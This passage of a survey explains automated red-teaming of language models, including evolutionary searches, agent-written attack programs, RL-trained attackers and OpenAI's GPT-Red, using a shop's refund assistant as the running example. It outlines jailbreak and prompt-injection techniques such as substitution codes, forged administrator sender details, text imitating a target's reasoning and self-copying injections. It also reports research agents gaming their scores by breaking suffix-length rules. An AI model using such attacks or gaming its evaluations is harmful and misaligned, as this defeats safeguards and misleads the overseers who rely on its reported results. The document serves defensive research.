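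GCG's suffixes also look like gibberish, so a filter that measures how improbable a text is can catch them. The search changes only the suffix, although a small change to the request itself may be enough. One researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

### Evolution and fuzzing

Evolutionary searches work on a population of prompts. In each generation, the program scores the prompts, keeps the better ones and produces new ones by altering a survivor (mutation) or combining parts of several (crossover). Crossover lets the search reuse a useful idea from an otherwise mediocre prompt.

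AutoDAN starts from existing jailbreak templates written by people and changes their words and sentences. Its output is readable, so it is harder to filter than a GCG suffix. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, class it with GCG as a white-box method, so the shop could not run it directly on its rented model. Several research groups have called their algorithms AutoDAN, and one of the others is a variant of GCG that penalises unreadable suffixes.

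GPTFuzzer borrows from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. It alters a template from a collection of existing jailbreak templates, inserts a harmful request and sends the result to the target. It adds successful templates to the collection so that they can be altered further. The method needs only black-box access, but it has to start with jailbreaks that work. The templates it finds are also likely to resemble the original ones, which helps a developer who already knows the originals.

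These searches can produce a hundred versions of a single attack. Rainbow Teaming, from 2024, avoids this by dividing the attacks into a grid, with risks along one side and styles of attack along the other. Fraud by role-play might be one cell, and fraud by appeal to authority another. The search works as follows:

1. Take an attack from the grid and choose a cell to aim for.
2. Have a language model rewrite the attack to suit that cell's risk and style.
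3. Send the new attack to the target and have a judge compare the reply with the reply to the attack that already occupies the cell.
4. Keep whichever attack did better.

The search compares each attack only with others in the same cell, so a very effective role-play prompt can't displace the attacks in other cells. It produces a collection of attacks, and the cells that stay empty or hold only weak attacks give the team a rough idea of where the target resists attack. But the search can cover only the risks and styles on its two lists, so the grid will have no cell for attacks through delivery notes if nobody at the shop thinks to list them.

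Alotaibi and Ahmed's own method, REPRO, is an evolutionary search designed to keep computing costs low. It runs a compressed model with 7 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card. The model turns one seed attack into a population of 24. After each generation, the program sorts the target's refusals into six types, such as ethical objections and deflections, and chooses from a library of 58 strategies based on the refusals and past successes. The small model then mutates and combines the surviving attacks, and criticises its own drafts before any reach the target.

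Alotaibi and Ahmed report a success rate of 100% on all 36 models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1. In a sample of 211 goals on five of the models, the median search took 24 prompts, so the first population was enough for at least half of the goals. The longest search took 5,589 prompts, which corresponds to the initial 24 and 265 further generations of 21, because the top three attacks from each generation carry over without a new test.

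Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the judge guiding the search behind the 100% figure also decides the final result, and that the search stops as soon as this judge accepts a reply. Each search therefore has many chances to find a reply that the judge wrongly accepts. If a judge wrongly accepted one harmless reply in a hundred, and its mistakes were independent, 24 attempts would produce at least one false success about 21% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed also had two other models re-score 365 replies, and when the judges disagreed, REPRO's was usually stricter. This makes it less likely that REPRO's judge is generally lenient, but it can't show how many of the final successes were real ("Judging attacks and measuring success rates").

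Earlier runs may also have contributed to the speed. Up to eight of the first 24 prompts could come from attacks that had worked on previous goals, and the strategy library grew from one target to the next. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the components separately, without the saved attacks, they detected no benefit within 100 rounds from sorting the refusals. REPRO is good evidence that a small model can find attacks on many larger ones, but weaker evidence about why it succeeds.

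### Searching over strategies and programs

In all of these methods, a person fixes the procedure in advance. Newer systems also search over the procedure, or at least over the instructions given to the attacker model.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a public collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics. One request and two tactics can be combined in more than 8 trillion ways. An earlier method, WildTeaming, chose combinations at random and asked an attacker model to write an attack from each. Zymet and colleagues kept the untrained attacker model but added a small neural network, with a few thousand weights, to choose the combinations. In each round, the network predicts how likely each of 500 random combinations is to succeed. The method adds some randomness where the predictions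 are uncertain, so that unfamiliar combinations are also sometimes chosen. The attacker model then writes the attack, and the result is used to update the network.

In tests of 10,000 attempts on each of three open models, a version of the network that strongly favoured known successes did much better than random choice. On Llama 3.3 70B, 55.8% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 18.3% for WildTeaming and 24.7% for a version of the network that explored more widely. A red team has to choose between finding more successes and finding more kinds of success, and a single success rate doesn't measure variety.

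Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, gave the search much more freedom. AutoRISE uses a coding agent, which can write and run programs, to edit a single file containing the entire attack program. The file determines which techniques to use, how to combine them and which target should receive which attack. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. The agent reads detailed results from the last cycle and forms a hypothesis about why attacks succeeded or failed.
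2. It edits the attack program to test the hypothesis.
3. A separate program, which the agent may not change, runs the attacks for five minutes and scores them.
4. The agent keeps the edit if the score went up and otherwise undoes it. In both cases it writes down what it learned.

The score is

$$S=0.6\,r+0.1\,(d+n+c+t)$$

where *r* is the share of attempts that at least two of three judge models accept. The other terms reward attacks that differ from one another (*d*), differ from those of recent cycles (*n*), cover many kinds of harm (*c*) and succeed on many targets (*t*). A program that repeated one reliable trick could therefore earn most of the 0.6 but little of the rest.

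To test whether the extra freedom mattered, Gautam and colleagues ran three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. In the later cycles, an agent that could only adjust numbers, such as how often to use each technique, succeeded in 46% of attempts. An agent that could also add new written techniques succeeded in 64%, and one that could rewrite the whole program succeeded in 79%. They ran each version only once, on one target, so the exact gaps may not hold elsewhere, but the order is plausible. The unrestricted agent wrote code that combined techniques and chose different ones for different kinds of harm, which the other two could not do.

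Gautam and colleagues then ran the full system twice. In the first run, on four easier targets, the agent relied mostly on familiar techniques such as role-play. The second run targeted two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, on which the starting techniques succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time. The agent came to rely on two other techniques, which together produced 97% of the successes. One teaches the target a substitution code through examples and then makes the request in code, and the other places a long series of harmless questions and answers before the harmful request. Gautam and colleagues call these techniques the agent's inventions, but the agent's instructions included hints about strategies for advanced models, so it is unclear how much it devised on its own.

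The researchers selected 200 successful prompts from each run and sent them to 11 models. For seven of these models, the table shows the share of prompts that succeeded, alongside the best result from eight existing attack collections.

| Target | Best existing collection | Prompts from the easier run | Prompts from the harder run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.6% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
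| Kimi K2.5 | 24.6% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 28.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (attacked in the harder run) | 1.4% | 3.0% | 12.2% |
| o4-mini (attacked in the harder run) | 11.0% | 3.0% | 26.8% |

The existing collections were at a disadvantage because some consist largely of plain harmful requests and Gautam and colleagues did not adapt any of them to the targets. Still, the results show how quickly a fixed collection becomes less effective. AdvBench, the set of requests that Zou and colleagues wrote for GCG, never succeeded on GPT-5.4. The prompts from the harder run transferred better to Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, perhaps because strong targets forced the agent to find more general weaknesses. The harder run was also longer, at 150 cycles compared with 36, which may have contributed.

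The two runs together cost $116, took about 15 hours, and needed no training or in-house GPUs, so a small company could afford them. The company should save more than just the successful prompts, however, because when Gautam and colleagues sent those prompts again, they worked only about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

*Claudini* (2026) applies the same idea to GCG. An agent starts with more than 30 published algorithms for finding suffixes, along with their results. It writes a new algorithm, runs it with a fixed amount of computing power, looks at the loss and tries again, usually for about 100 rounds. Its output is a general algorithm, which a red team can run on a target to produce suffixes. Like GCG, these algorithms need white-box access.

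In one experiment, the agent used a single harmful request to develop its algorithms against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safeguard classifier from OpenAI. Its best algorithm then fooled the classifier on 80% of 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 48% for the best published algorithm ("Turning findings into fixes and release decisions"). The published algorithm had a lower loss on the original request (0.02 against 0.13) but a higher loss on the new ones (0.91 against 0.23), so it had overfitted far more.

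A second experiment tested whether the algorithms would work on a different task. The agent developed them by forcing three small open models to produce random strings of tokens, which have no meaning to exploit. *Claudini* then used the algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that the agent had never practised on and that was trained to ignore instructions hidden in data. The best ones succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best earlier algorithm succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. Success meant getting the model to output one specific word, which is much easier than getting the shop's assistant to complete a refund.

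The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas. One agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a best loss of 2.12 when it began with only GCG and an internet connection, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. Its few original ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search got stuck, such as changing several tokens at random after a period without progress.

The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving their algorithms. After about 95 rounds in the first experiment, the agent began to use longer suffixes than the rules allowed and to start each search from the previous best answer. This lowered the loss on the training request but did not help on new ones. Because the suffix was longer than the required output string, another agent, running GPT-5.5, put the string into the starting suffix. The researchers excluded that result. They caught such cases partly because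 they tested every algorithm on examples the agents had never seen. Any red team using this kind of search would need to do the same.

*Claudini* argues that nobody should accept a new defence as robust until its developers show that it survives this kind of attack. This is a reasonable requirement for open models and for defences whose developers can give testers the weights. It is harder to apply to the shop's assistant, because the red team would have to rely on transfer or ask the model's developer to run the test.

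### Choosing a search and reading its success rate

| Method | Input | Output | Access to the target | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A goal and an attacker model | A readable prompt | Black-box | Tries similar ideas and drifts off the goal |
| TAP | The same, plus an evaluator | A readable prompt | Black-box | Uses many prompts on a resistant target and may still fail |
| GCG | Requests and a chosen opening | An unreadable suffix | White-box, or transfer from an open model | Overfits, and filters can spot the suffix |
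| AutoDAN | Existing jailbreak templates | A readable prompt | White-box | Cannot run directly on a rented model |
| GPTFuzzer | Existing jailbreak templates | More templates | Black-box | Stays close to the originals |
| Rainbow Teaming | Lists of risks and attack styles | A grid of attacks | Black-box | Misses anything outside the lists |
| REPRO | A goal, a seed attack and a strategy library | A readable prompt | Black-box | May satisfy the judge without achieving the goal |
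| Adaptive Instruction Composition | Collections of requests and tactics | Many attacks | Black-box | Concentrates on a few successful combinations |
| AutoRISE | A starting attack program and several targets | A better program and its attacks | Black-box | Many attacks fail when repeated |
| Claudini | Published algorithms and open models | A new algorithm | White-box | The agent games its score |

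Seven of these methods would work on the shop's assistant as it stands. PAIR is the easiest to set up and would probably find obvious weaknesses. AutoRISE makes more sense if the simpler searches find nothing, since it can change its approach.

Whichever the shop chooses, it will have to interpret the success rate according to what was counted. The two broadest tests from 2026 covered different models and measured different things, so their results are hard to compare. REPRO succeeded everywhere, while AutoRISE's best prompts succeeded only 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted the share of goals that a search eventually achieved, whereas Gautam and colleagues counted the share of fixed prompts that worked when sent. An attacker who succeeded on 12.2% of independent attempts would have about a 96% chance of at least one success in 24. Real attempts are not independent,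 since a target that resists one version of an attack will often resist the next, but a low rate per attempt can still mean a high rate per goal.

The shop should therefore set a query budget, the maximum number of messages the attacker may send, before it starts a search. One person could probably email the support inbox 24 times unnoticed, but 5,589 emails would be hard to miss.

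## Training models to attack by reinforcement learning

In PAIR and TAP, the attacker model improves its prompts during a search because the software keeps showing it the target's replies, but it is no better at attacking once the search ends. Training instead changes the attacker model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write the kinds of prompt that have worked. This takes far more attempts than a single search, but the model keeps what it has learned and can use it on the next goal. Only the attacker's weights change, so black-box access to the target is enough.

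### The first trained attackers

Most of this work builds on an experiment at DeepMind by Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and the failure they looked for was an offensive reply. Another copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that each answer was offensive. They compared four ways of producing the questions:

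1. **Prompting.** The attacker model continued a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies.
2. **Prompting with examples.** The software added five of those questions to the prompt and favoured the ones that had worked. A question that the classifier had scored at 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one scored at 0.1.
3. **Supervised training.** The attacker model trained on the questions that had drawn offensive replies, so that it would write more like them.
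4. **Reinforcement learning.** Starting from the supervised model, the attacker wrote new questions, received a reward for each reply and adjusted its weights to make well-rewarded questions more likely.

The reward in the last method was

$$R=-\log(1-r)$$

where *r* is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is about 0.7 when *r* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *r* is 0.99, so the attacker gains a lot by moving from a doubtful case to a clear one.

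An attacker that pursues only this reward may drift into text that nobody would write. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The first term falls as the rewards rise. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the attacker's probabilities for the next token, *p*, have moved from those of the starting model, *p*<sub>0</sub>. The penalty at each token is zero if the two models' probabilities match, and 4.6 if the attacker is certain of a token to which the starting model gave a probability of 1%. The weight α sets how much the penalty counts.

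With α at 0.3, the lowest value tested, more than 40% of the attacker's questions drew offensive replies. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to ask the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, a question it answered badly. With α at 0.4, the questions were less effective and more varied, roughly matching a set that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier study.

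The classifier's errors limit the method too. People can later check harmless replies that it wrongly flags, but if it misses a kind of harm, the attacker receives no reward for finding it and will learn to elicit other kinds instead. This is one reason Perez and colleagues present the method as an addition to manual testing.

### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Suppose one email gets an undeserved refund from the shop's assistant 60% of the time, and ten very different emails each do so 50% of the time. An attacker that maximises its average reward should send the first email every time, so the shop would learn hardly anything about the other ten weaknesses, even after thousands of attacks. Even if all eleven emails worked equally well, training would tend to settle on a few, because the attacker would send whichever emails happened to succeed early more often and collect more rewards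 for them.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that the usual objective does not reward the attacker for trying something new. A stronger KL penalty makes the prompts more varied, but it does this by keeping the attacker closer to a model that was not good at attacking.

Their solution borrows from research on curiosity in reinforcement learning, where a program earns a bonus for reaching situations it hasn't met before. The attacker, π, maximises the average value of

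$$R(y)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x\mid z)+\sum_i\lambda_i B_i(x)$$

Here *z* is the attacker's instruction, *x* is the prompt it writes, *y* is the target's reply and the λs are weights. The first two terms are the familiar reward and penalty. The third, an entropy bonus, is larger when the attacker gave its prompt a low probability, so it encourages unpredictable choices. But an attacker could still choose unpredictably among the same twenty prompts forever. The last terms prevent this by comparing each prompt with all the earlier ones, which reduces the reward for a prompt each time it is repeated. One term lowers the reward when the prompt shares sequences of words with earlier prompts, and the other when it has a similar meaning, according to a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers (embeddings).

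Hong and colleagues tested this using GPT-2, a very small model with 137 million parameters, as the attacker. In one task, it added a few words to a cut-off film review to make another copy of GPT-2 continue with toxic text. It provoked about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning did, with much more varied prompts. Against models trained to follow instructions, its prompts were both more varied and more effective, probably because exploring led it to better attacks. Rewarding variety in the target's *replies* instead did not make the prompts nearly as varied, since repeated prompts can produce varied replies.

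These results depend on how one measures variety. Hong and colleagues measured it by word overlap and embedding distance, which are close to what they had rewarded. When a group at OpenAI later tried the curiosity method on a stronger target, the attacks scored reasonably well for variety but looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

### Choosing the goals separately

That group, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), proposed a different remedy in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. An untrained language model is good at thinking of many things that could go wrong and bad at making them happen. A trained attacker has the opposite problem. They therefore gave each model the job it was suited to:

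1. A language model writes a long list of goals or extracts them from an existing collection of attacks. For each goal, it also writes a criterion that a judge can check with a yes-or-no question.
2. The attacker model receives one goal with a simple example attack, and writes its own attack.
3. The target replies. A judge model answers the question for that goal, and its probability of "yes" becomes the success score.
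4. The software asks the attacker for a different attack on the same goal. During training, the attacker makes five attempts in a row and can read its earlier ones.

For the shop, one attack goal might be to get a refund without returning the item, and another might be to get the application to disclose a customer's address. An attacker that had learned only how to get the refund would fail at the second goal.

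The complete reward is a product:

$$R=R_{\mathrm{success}}\times R_{\mathrm{example}}\times R_{\mathrm{div}}\times R_{\mathrm{length}}$$

*R*<sub>example</sub> applies to the first attempt and is higher if the attack resembles the example. This encourages variety because the examples differ from goal to goal, so attacks that stay near them differ too. *R*<sub>length</sub> penalises long attacks, because the attacker would otherwise make its attempts look different by padding them with arbitrary text. Multiplying the terms keeps the reward low when any one of them is low. A success score of 0.9 and a diversity score of 0.1 have an average of 0.5, but their product is 0.09.

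*R*<sub>div</sub> applies from the second attempt onwards:

$$R_{\mathrm{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p_t),\,\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

The software compares the new attack, *p<sub>T</sub>*, with the most similar earlier one. It first removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, which leaves mainly the style. Without this step, two attacks that both asked for a satirical article could count as different because the articles had different subjects.

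Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows results for jailbreaks, averaged over ten attempts per goal. Higher scores mean more variety.

| Method | Overall variety | Variety of style | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
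| Curiosity bonuses | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals, one step | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals, several steps | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Separate goals, several steps, style only | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The new methods produced much more varied attacks but succeeded somewhat less often. An attack counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply, whether or not the reply achieved the assigned goal. Judged by the criterion for that goal, the one-step attacker succeeded only 15% of the time and the multi-step attackers only 3%. Their reward averaged the two scores, and they mostly learned to trigger the classifier.

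This conflict did not arise for indirect prompt injection, because no general classifier exists for it. A reply that contains a link may be right for one user and wrong for another, so each attack could be judged only by the question specific to its goal. The attackers trained on web pages and were then tested on the results of other tools. The attacker rewarded for varying its style succeeded in 35% of attempts, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker. Beutel and colleagues warn that results varied considerably between training runs, and that an attacker can still earn its reward when the judge wrongly counts an attack as a success.

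### Goals the attacker has not practised

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, by Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), addresses the problem of having to train a new attacker for each new concern. Its attacker takes a description of a goal in ordinary language, and the goal need not have been part of its training.

A large language model first expands the description of a goal, such as generating malicious software, by listing specific examples, suggesting ways to disguise the request and writing a rubric for judging replies. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model (Qwen3-8B), then turns an example and a disguise into an attack. It receives a reward of 1 if a judge using the rubric decides the attack worked, 0 if it failed, and −0.2 if the output was so badly formatted that the software couldn't find an attack in it.

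The attacker that did best in validation improved mostly on the goals it had practised. Its success rate on new examples of those goals rose from 33.89% before training to 85%, while its rate on goals it had never practised rose from 20.87% to 29.35%. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on unpractised goals. For some unpractised goals, success peaked before training ended.

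The test on new goals used separate detectors, many of which match fixed patterns in the text, so the attacker couldn't benefit from having learned to satisfy the training judge. For a few goals, every attack failed because the expanded descriptions differed so much from the originals that the attacker was trying to produce something the detector did not check for.

Training did not make the attacks more varied. Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity reward, which improved both variety and success on new goals in some training runs but made others collapse.

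### Training the attacker and the target together

All of these attackers were trained against a target that stayed the same. Once a developer repairs the target, the methods the attacker learned may stop working, and the developer has to retrain the attacker. Several groups have instead trained the attacker and the target against each other.

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trained an attacker model and a target model in alternating rounds, using supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Both models started from a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts similar to its earlier successful ones, and the target answered them. Two scoring models rated the answers for safety and helpfulness. The attacker was then trained on the prompts that had produced unsafe answers, and the target on the answers that had scored well on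 both scales.

The helpfulness score was meant to stop the target from learning to refuse everything. One blunt refusal scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so Ge and colleagues left it out of the training data. After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe answers to hostile prompts had fallen by up to 84.7%, while its helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed about the same. By the last round, the new prompts were changing little, and they had to sample several answers to each one to find enough training data.

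*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender while training continuously updates its weights. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request. As the defender, it answers the new version without access to the attacker's reasoning. A classifier then judges the exchange.

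The main reward is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The defender gains if its answer is harmless and loses if it is harmful. It also gains by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses by doing the reverse. Without the penalty for refusing harmless requests, refusing everything would be a perfect defence. The penalty also means that the attacker can win by making a harmless request look so suspicious that the defender refuses it.

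Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this game, the defender is safe against every input once the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero and that harmful answers score below zero. At equilibrium, the defender's average score must be at least zero, since it could get zero by always refusing. If some prompt brought the score below zero, the attacker could do better by using only that prompt, so no such prompt exists.

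The theorem describes the end point of perfect training, and a response counts as "safe" if the scoring model rates it safe. Real training falls well short of this. For Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate of PAIR from 21.8% to 10.8%, but the success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that plans over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%.

Attacks were more varied when the attacker trained by self-play, in which the defender learns too. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, because the defender learned to resist whatever the attacker used most. Self-play also made the defender more resistant to one collection of disguised harmful requests, of which 37.2% succeeded, compared with 50.5% after similar training on a fixed set of attacks.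 On another collection, the two kinds of training did about equally well.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced an attacker trained by self-play on a much larger scale. According to Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, it started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. In the accompanying announcement, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI explains that its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests and that existing red teaming methods could not keep up.

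GPT-Red's main purpose is prompt injection. Under its threat model, it can change one tool response, such as an email or a search result, or a small set of unimportant files, but not files that contain the user's own instructions. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original text it will alter, and it may query the target a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes receives a record of everything the target did, and often the probabilities the target gave to its tokens.

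Like GPT-Red, the fraudster in the shop example could change one email, but would know far less. GPT-Red's results are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast of ordinary fraud.

Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The software chooses a task, with a conversation and a set of files, and one of several defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. It gives GPT-Red the information that the threat model allows.
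3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. The software discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The software calculates the rewards. GPT-Red earns one for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting and completing the user's task.
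7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender can't protect itself from injection by ignoring everything it reads, because it must also finish its task. An assistant that handles the shop's emails, for example, has to open them to be useful.

The third step resembles PAIR, but GPT-Red chooses how to search. It can write programs that test many variations, and in one exercise it narrowed down a secret number with a series of well-chosen queries. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that revised its prompts in sequence did better than one that made the same number of independent attempts, especially when there were many attempts. PAIR had worked best with many short searches, so newer models may be better at using a long history of earlier attempts.

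### Keeping the attacks valid and varied

The checks in the fourth step matter because an attacker trained this hard will use any shortcut. Programs and language models therefore check that an attack respects limits such as length and format. For example, someone who controls a web page can change its text, but not the format in which a search tool returns it. In the jailbreak tasks, the checks also reject prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation, and prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, since the answer would tell the user nothing new.

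Wallace and colleagues judged these checks highly effective after a qualitative review, but their attackers often exploited ambiguities in the rules. In one task, the target had instructions not to use emojis or symbols. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Human contestants had found similar loopholes ("How human red teams work"). A developer that trained its model on many such cases would teach it to satisfy a faulty rule.

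OpenAI relied mainly on using many defenders to keep the attacks varied. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. That works less well against defenders with different strengths, because the attacker has to find each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks developed for one did not always work on the other eight. Using many defenders achieves something similar to Beutel and colleagues' diversity reward without requiring anyone to define diversity.

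GPT-Red's methods also became more complicated during training. It started with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and later learned to write text that imitates the target's private reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's plan as its own. Wallace and colleagues hadn't seen this class of attack before, although another group discovered it at about the same time.

### GPT-Red against people and a vending machine

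To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the second Gray Swan contest ("How human red teams work"), removed the contestants' attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. The target was GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's figures, reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

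Part of this gap comes from access to the target rather than training. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the contestants when it couldn't test its attacks, and much better when it could try drafts on the target first. GPT-Red, with the same access, did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The contest couldn't test this because the organisers had already decided what the attacker could change and what counted as success ("Human and automated red teams compared").

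A second comparison shows the benefit of training more clearly. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools to attack a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to solve harder ones.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working business. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had installed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The machine's agent talked to customers over the messaging service Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three on the real machine. The successful attack used false sender information to pass as a trusted administrator.

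The vending machine is the closest of these tests to the shop. Its agent acted on a claim of authority that appeared only in the text of a message, which is the kind of mistake the shop should guard against most. The shop could remove that weakness by having its payment software check who is asking, independently of the model ("Testing the whole application for security vulnerabilities"). However, GPT-Red had a description of the system and a copy to practise on, which an outside fraudster would not have.

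### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red to make its own models more robust. It had used attacks from earlier versions in training since GPT-5.2, and it used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues tested the result in several ways:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest scenarios held out of training | New attacks by GPT-Red | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
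| Recorded attacks from the same contest | Human contestants | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| Attacks that imitate the target's reasoning | An attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Strong attacks, data sets and a whole field of work held out of training | Mainly GPT-Red | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |

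The last row gives the least favorable result and probably the most informative one. In this test, Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept all agentic coding tasks out of the training. The model resisted most attacks of kinds that were not in its training, so it had clearly learned something general, but many of the strongest attacks still worked.

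The contest result is impressive, particularly because OpenAI ran it without the additional safeguards that protect its products. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so GPT-Red may be an unusually easy opponent for it. The recorded human attacks come from a different source, but they do not adapt to the model, and people wrote them to attack older models. A better test would use new attacks, adapted to GPT-5.6, by people or another company's system. Even a rate just under 4% per attempt leaves a real risk if the attacker can try many times.

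The comparison with GPT-5.1 can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because the two models differ in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues got better evidence from a smaller experiment, in which they trained copies of a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: one that only followed written instructions, one that could also test its attacks, and one that learned through self-play. The model trained against the self-play attacker became robust fastest and ended up the most robust.

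Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved". GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks that use images or develop over several turns, so its results are less informative about these. Some of the tests contain ambiguous cases or grading errors, which can prevent any model from getting a perfect score.

In June 2026, while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, OpenAI discovered prompt injections that copy themselves, according to the Chinese trade press article *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026). An agent that reads one may reproduce it in the emails or files it writes, where other agents can pick it up, much as Greshake and colleagues predicted in 2023. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI observed no effects outside its simulations. The company now includes self-copying among the goals it uses to train future models.

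Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI has not released GPT-Red because it could be misused. The shop can still benefit from GPT-Red by renting a model that OpenAI has trained with GPT-Red's attacks. To look for failures in its own refund rules, the shop would need one of the searches it can run itself, or a small attacker trained as Padmakumar and colleagues describe.

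## Judging attacks and measuring success rates

Someone has to decide which attacks worked, whether they come from people, a search or a trained attacker. For the shop's refunds, a program can do this by checking the dummy payment log against the returns policy. But it checks only what its author thought of, so if an attack gets the assistant to send out a free replacement, a program that looks for refunds will record the attack as a failure. A program can also count something harmless as a success. During GPT-Red's training, for example, OpenAI's scoring program wrongly counted Chinese characters as forbidden symbols.

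Some failures happen only in the text of the reply. To test for leaks, the shop can put an invented customer in its test data and search the replies for that customer's address. The search would miss an address that the assistant translated or spelled out letter by letter. No simple search can recognise usable instructions for a weapon, so a judge has to read the reply. The judge may be a person, a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with written instructions.

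### Replies that comply but don't help

The crudest way to judge a jailbreak is to search the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't" and count a success if none appears. This method counts nonsensical replies as successes, because they contain none of those phrases.

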